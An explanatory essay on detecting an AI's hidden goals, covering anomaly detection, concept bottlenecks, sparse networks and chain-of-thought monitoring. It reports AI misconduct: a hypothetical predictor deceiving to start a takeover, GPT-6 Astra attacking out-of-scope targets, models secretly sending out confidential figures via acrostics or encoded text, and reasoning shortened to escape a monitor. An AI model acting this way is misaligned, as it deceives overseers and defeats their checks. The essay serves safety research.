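ARC hoped in 2022 that anomaly detection would expose an AI that hides its goals. Suppose a video predictor wants as many paperclips as possible. During training, it predicts accurately because it would not survive otherwise, and its predictions vary because its beliefs about the world vary. Once deployed, it makes false predictions to help start a robot rebellion, so its strategy now explains why they vary. An anomaly detector could flag that change even if the designers had no detector for paperclips or for wanting them.

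Whether the detector would raise an alarm depends on how finely the explanation distinguishes between reasons. At a coarse level, the AI always did whatever would lead to the most paperclips, so the betrayal has the usual explanation. At a finer level, the dishonest predictions have different causes from the usual honest ones, but so do many harmless predictions, such as the first one after an earthquake. A detector sensitive enough to catch the betrayal would probably also raise more false alarms.

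If there is no alarm, designers know only that the AI is working as it did in the trusted cases. Suppose an AI has wanted pictures of diamonds since early in training but has never had a chance to fake one. It would not set off the alarm until it tried to fake one, and by then it might be too late to shut it down.

An estimator could give an earlier warning, but it would not describe what the AI wants either. In a reply to a commenter on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says that the word "trying" would never appear in the system's output. If a chess program sometimes chose to play badly, the estimator would report a lower chance of winning in those games. Designers worried about a takeover could ask the estimator for the probability that an investigation of an incident would find something horribly wrong. That probability should rise sharply once the AI began to attempt a takeover.

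This would not catch an AI that could take over without leaving anything for investigators to find. To rule that out, designers would have to ask about the causes of their observations, for example about the diamond instead of its picture. Christiano has some ideas for defining the diamond as whatever normally causes certain patterns in the camera footage, but says they are far from complete.

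## Can designers choose the framework instead of discovering it?

Every method so far lets the AI learn whatever framework predicts best, and designers then have to find their concepts in it. They could instead restrict how the AI models the world, so that they can write a detector in advance for a framework they already know. Arbital calls the theoretical version of this a "transparent prior". A prior is the weight an agent gives to each hypothesis before seeing any evidence. A transparent prior gives weight only to hypotheses written in a language that people know how to search.

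Suppose designers require every hypothesis to consist of objects, causal relations between them, and a hierarchy of categories based on similarity. They would then know where to find the list of categories in each hypothesis. They would hope that the simplest hypothesis that predicts well already includes a category for diamond, because that category is useful for prediction, but they would still have to work out which category it is. Even with this restriction, the language used to write hypotheses could be flexible enough to produce any computable sequence of observations.

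This flexibility is also the idea's weakness, because a language that can describe anything can describe a computer. If the world doesn't fit the language well, the simplest accurate hypothesis may, as with AIXI-atomic, describe a machine made of the permitted objects that models the world in some other way. The list of categories would then describe parts of the machine, and diamond would be represented somewhere in the data the machine processes. A less flexible language would prevent this, but it might also leave the AI unable to learn things that are true.

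There is also no formal theory of a prior over models that work at several levels of detail, so engineers have tried simpler restrictions on the networks they train.

### Networks that predict through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model has two parts, as *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) explains. The first, g, converts an input x into a list of predicted concepts ĉ, and the second, f, predicts the answer from that list:

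ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

Designers choose the model's concepts in advance. A model for the SmartVault might have one unit for "diamond present" and another for "door undamaged". A detector for the diamond would only have to read the first unit.

A unit can carry more information than its name suggests, a problem researchers call leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that predicts whether someone is male. The model improves its answers by encoding the name of a basketball team in the unit for "young". This is possible because a unit usually outputs a number instead of a yes or no. It could output 0.9 for young people connected with the team and 0.7 for other young people. Both round to "yes", so the unit would still look accurate.

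Leakage doesn't reduce a model's performance, so researchers have to test for it separately. In one test, they train a simple classifier to predict the answer from the true concepts and another to predict it from the model's concept units. If the second classifier does better, the units must contain something extra. *CBM-Bench* (2026) uses a score for each concept:

leakage = max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y))

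Here c is the true value of the concept, ĉ is the unit's output, and I is the number of bits of information each gives about the answer y. H(y) is the total uncertainty about the answer. Suppose the answer is equally likely to be yes or no, so H(y) is 1 bit. If knowing whether someone is young gives 0.10 bits about the answer and the unit's output gives 0.15 bits, the leakage is 0.05.

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports two kinds of leakage for four designs, based on one training run each. The first is leakage about the answer, and the second is extra information that the units carry about one another:

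| Design | Leakage about the answer | Leakage between concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| Concept embedding model (a list of numbers for each concept) | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| Probabilistic model (a distribution for each concept) | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| Energy-based model | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

The energy-based model has almost no leakage because it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts. A detector that read its concept units would therefore reveal little about why the model gave its answer, even if those units are clean.

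The simplest remedy is to round every unit to yes or no before the second part of the network receives it, so that ten units can carry at most ten bits. But *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out that the chosen set of concepts limits how accurate and interpretable any design can be at once. If the set leaves out something the task requires, the model must either leak information or lose accuracy. Some designs therefore add a bypass that gives the second part unrestricted information about the input. According to *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), removing such a bypass can make a model much less accurate, but keeping it lets information outside the named concepts directly affect the answer.

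This trade-off would be especially severe for an AI that discovers things people don't know, since a fixed list of human concepts wouldn't include them. Even a perfectly clean unit might reflect only what the video shows, as the human simulator does. The bottleneck determines where a concept is stored, but designers still depend on labels to determine which concept it is.

### Networks with few connections

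Designers could let the network learn its own concepts and restrict only how it uses them. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models in which most of the weights were zero. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained. Each neuron therefore had far fewer connections than in an ordinary network, which makes the network less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

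The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible continuations. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit (a set of connected parts) that could do it with every other part fixed at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. When the researchers disabled only the parts in a circuit, the model did much worse at the task.

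One circuit determines whether quoted text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. One of its neurons detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later component uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the place where the text should end. The full circuit has 12 parts and nine connections. Its four main components have only 41 connections to the whole network, so the researchers think someone might have been able to trace the circuit without knowing the task. This would help designers who don't know what concepts to expect.

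A second circuit counts how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. From this description, the researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list incorrectly. They were right, and very long lists also caused this error in ordinary models of similar ability. However, this circuit's components have more than 1,000 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers doubt that anyone could trace it without examples of the task.

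*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) has since found that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights in such models can be explained one at a time, which is not true of ordinary models.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability, so a training run that now takes a month would take 8 to 83 years on the same hardware. Gao and colleagues also had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect the method to produce leading models. If Cammarata is right that most neurons in ordinary networks are already readable, the benefit would also be smaller than it first appeared.

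An option that needs less computation is to train a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with maps called bridges that convert each model's activations into the other's. In one test, the researchers changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to apply the change to the ordinary model, which became much more likely to output the other mark. They suggest building sparse models only for narrow but important subjects, such as deception or goal-seeking. This would save computation, but designers would again depend on a translation between the model they can read and the one in use.

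### Reasoning in words

Leading developers already use one restriction of this kind, although they adopted it to make models more capable. A language model can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces its next word. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains that a model solves a harder problem by writing down an intermediate result, which then becomes part of its input. Researchers call this text a chain of thought.

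This is convenient for a detector because the text is in a language people know before training begins. The detector can be a second language model, called a monitor, whose instructions designers write in advance. After AI agents hacked the company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, investigators used the agents' written reasoning to reconstruct what had happened, according to Tech Brew. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had called this kind of access a "new and fragile opportunity" in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*.

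The text is useful only if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways it can fail to do so, along with a test for each:

| Failure | Test |
|---|---|
| The model settles on an answer and then writes a justification for it | Add a hint that changes the answer, and check whether the reasoning mentions the hint |
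| The model needs the extra computation that writing allows, but the words don't describe it | Change or remove steps, and check whether performance falls as expected |
| The model hides information in its choice or order of words | Paraphrase the reasoning, and check whether performance falls |

How well monitors detect a piece of information also depends on how the model uses it. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites a benchmark in which a hint that mainly affected the final answer was harder for monitors to detect than a condition that shaped the steps before it. Written reasoning is therefore likely to be most informative about long plans, which people also have the most reason to monitor.

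Even accurate text may not reveal what a model wants, because it can show which considerations came up without showing how much weight the model gave them. The UK AI Security Institute gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra difficult cybersecurity tasks in simulated environments. In a subset of runs likely to lead to violations, the model always considered which targets were within the scope of the task, yet it often attacked targets outside it. It also frequently considered whether the environment was simulated, but the institute couldn't tell how much this affected the model's actions.

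### Is written reasoning becoming less informative?

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the most detailed measurements of a leading model. In these tests, the model performs a task, and a monitor then answers a question about what the model did, such as whether a hint influenced its answer. Some monitors see only the written reasoning, others only the model's actions and final answers, and others everything.

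Monitors that saw only the reasoning did worse with GPT-6 Astra than with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, for most lengths of reasoning. Much of the gap arose because Astra wrote less reasoning, sometimes almost none. When it wrote as much as Sol, the gap mostly closed, but not on every test. In one set of health questions, for example, a patient's opinion influenced Astra's answers, but its reasoning seemed to justify them on grounds independent of that opinion. Astra's final answers acknowledged the influence more often than Sol's did.

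Monitors that saw only actions did better with GPT-6 Astra than with the older model, but this was not always reassuring. In one test, both models secretly sent out the same confidential figures. The older model hid them in subtle ways, such as acrostics, while GPT-6 Astra usually put them in conspicuous blocks of encoded text, which made it easier to catch. Monitors that saw everything did worse with GPT-6 Astra overall.

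GPT-6 Astra can also do far more without any written reasoning. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task it can complete this way may have grown about tenfold. The model also has more control over what it writes. The news site Forkast reports that it scored 60.9 percent on a test of this control, up from 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI merely told the model that a monitor was reading its reasoning, the model sometimes wrote much less and escaped detection. OpenAI found no evidence that the model could hide complicated reasoning inside unrelated text, so tasks that require a long chain of thought should still be harder to conceal.

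Other developers report smaller changes. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind considers Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its earlier models but still legible, and finds no increase in the model's control over its reasoning once length is taken into account. Anthropic found slightly more control in Claude Mythos 5.1 than in an earlier model. Its audits also consistently find some unfaithful reasoning, although less in its more powerful models. The companies use different tests, so these results can't be used to rank them.

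Written reasoning can become less useful for monitoring even without a new architecture. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models do more without written reasoning as they get better at predicting text. Some changes in architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its reasoning. The researchers conclude that models will become harder to monitor this way as they become more intelligent, though both of their measures only approximate what a monitor would miss. If they are right, designers could keep requiring models to reason in words and still lose much of the benefit, because a capable model would need the words less.

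### Reasoning without words

Some architectures reduce the need for written reasoning. In a looped transformer, the network passes its activations through the same layers several times before choosing the next word. News organizations reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra uses such loops, but OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Hashim quotes, said that if the reports are true, this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

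Others find the change less dramatic. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* gives a guess of only three or four loops for the model, although it expresses concern about a race toward more. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calls looping "just a tiny architectural tweak" and notes that the developers of another model, Nanbeige 4.2, got the best results for their money with two passes and almost no improvement from more. OpenAI is also quite confident that changes in architecture did not cause GPT-6 Astra's greater control over its reasoning. A few loops therefore seem less important than the general trend, but a model with hundreds might not need to write down any of its reasoning.

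Latent reasoning models go further and replace the written steps themselves. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) describes how this works. At each step t, an ordinary model chooses a word and feeds it back in. A latent reasoning model instead feeds back a list of numbers computed from its own activations hₜ:

next input = g(hₜ)

Here g is either a learned function or one that leaves hₜ unchanged. The model repeats this step a fixed number of times and then writes its answer. A list of numbers can hold much more information than a single word, but designers who want to read it must again find concepts in an unknown framework.

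Researchers disagree about how readable these states are. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports that, in models with up to 8 billion parameters, researchers can identify what the states mean and change them to steer the model. But *CALR* (2026) describes a model that relied on its latent states even though swapping them between problems barely changed its accuracy, and decoding them recovered little about the particular problem. A detector might find nothing in those states because they contained little reasoning, not because it had failed to translate them.

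Designers can also compromise. *Training Continuous Chain of Thought Models* (2026) describes a method that restricts each latent state to a combination of word representations, so that people can convert it back into words. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) proposes replacing the lists of numbers with symbols from a fixed set, which are easier to inspect. *CALR* reports that one system with such symbols was more accurate than earlier latent methods. So readability and performance don't always conflict. However, these are research models, and no developer has confirmed using latent reasoning in a leading model.

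### Will developers accept the cost?

Competition may favor unrestricted models because restrictions can make models more expensive to build and run. A sparse network's circuits are 16 times smaller, but it needs at least 100 times as much computation, so no company is likely to build its main product this way. Written reasoning has survived at the largest scale because it made models better, but if a model can reach the same answer with fewer words, asking it to write more becomes an expense. Davies and Bearman expect that large gains in efficiency and ability will tempt developers to give up reasoning in words altogether. Each developer may also be unwilling to pay for readable reasoning unless it is assured that its competitors are doing the same. OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra is an example of this pressure. The company published the decline in GPT-6 Astra's monitorability, attracted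 considerable criticism, and released the model anyway. It justified the release by pointing to tests in which the model respected safety and security restrictions more often than its predecessor.

There is also evidence that the loss could shrink. Gao and colleagues found that making sparse models larger without adding nonzero weights improved their performance and readability. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) makes informative reasoning an explicit goal of training. This needs care, because a model trained against a monitor or any other detector may learn to evade it. In the GPT-6 Astra results, most of the difference disappeared when the model wrote more, which also suggests that some of the loss is recoverable.

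For now, the case for competition is stronger. The cheaper methods have been shown to work only in small models, while the decline in written reasoning has already appeared in a widely used one. Commercial pressure might weaken if outsiders could see the decline as it happened, so Davies and Bearman want developers to publish standard measurements and give qualified outsiders access to raw reasoning and details of the architecture. Each of the five kinds of information they ask for is already reported by at least one leading developer, but none reports all five. OpenAI says it will not accept a further decline beyond some limit without new ways to show that its models are aligned. It is investigating alternatives, including monitoring activations, which would again require detectors that work in a framework the designers did not choose.
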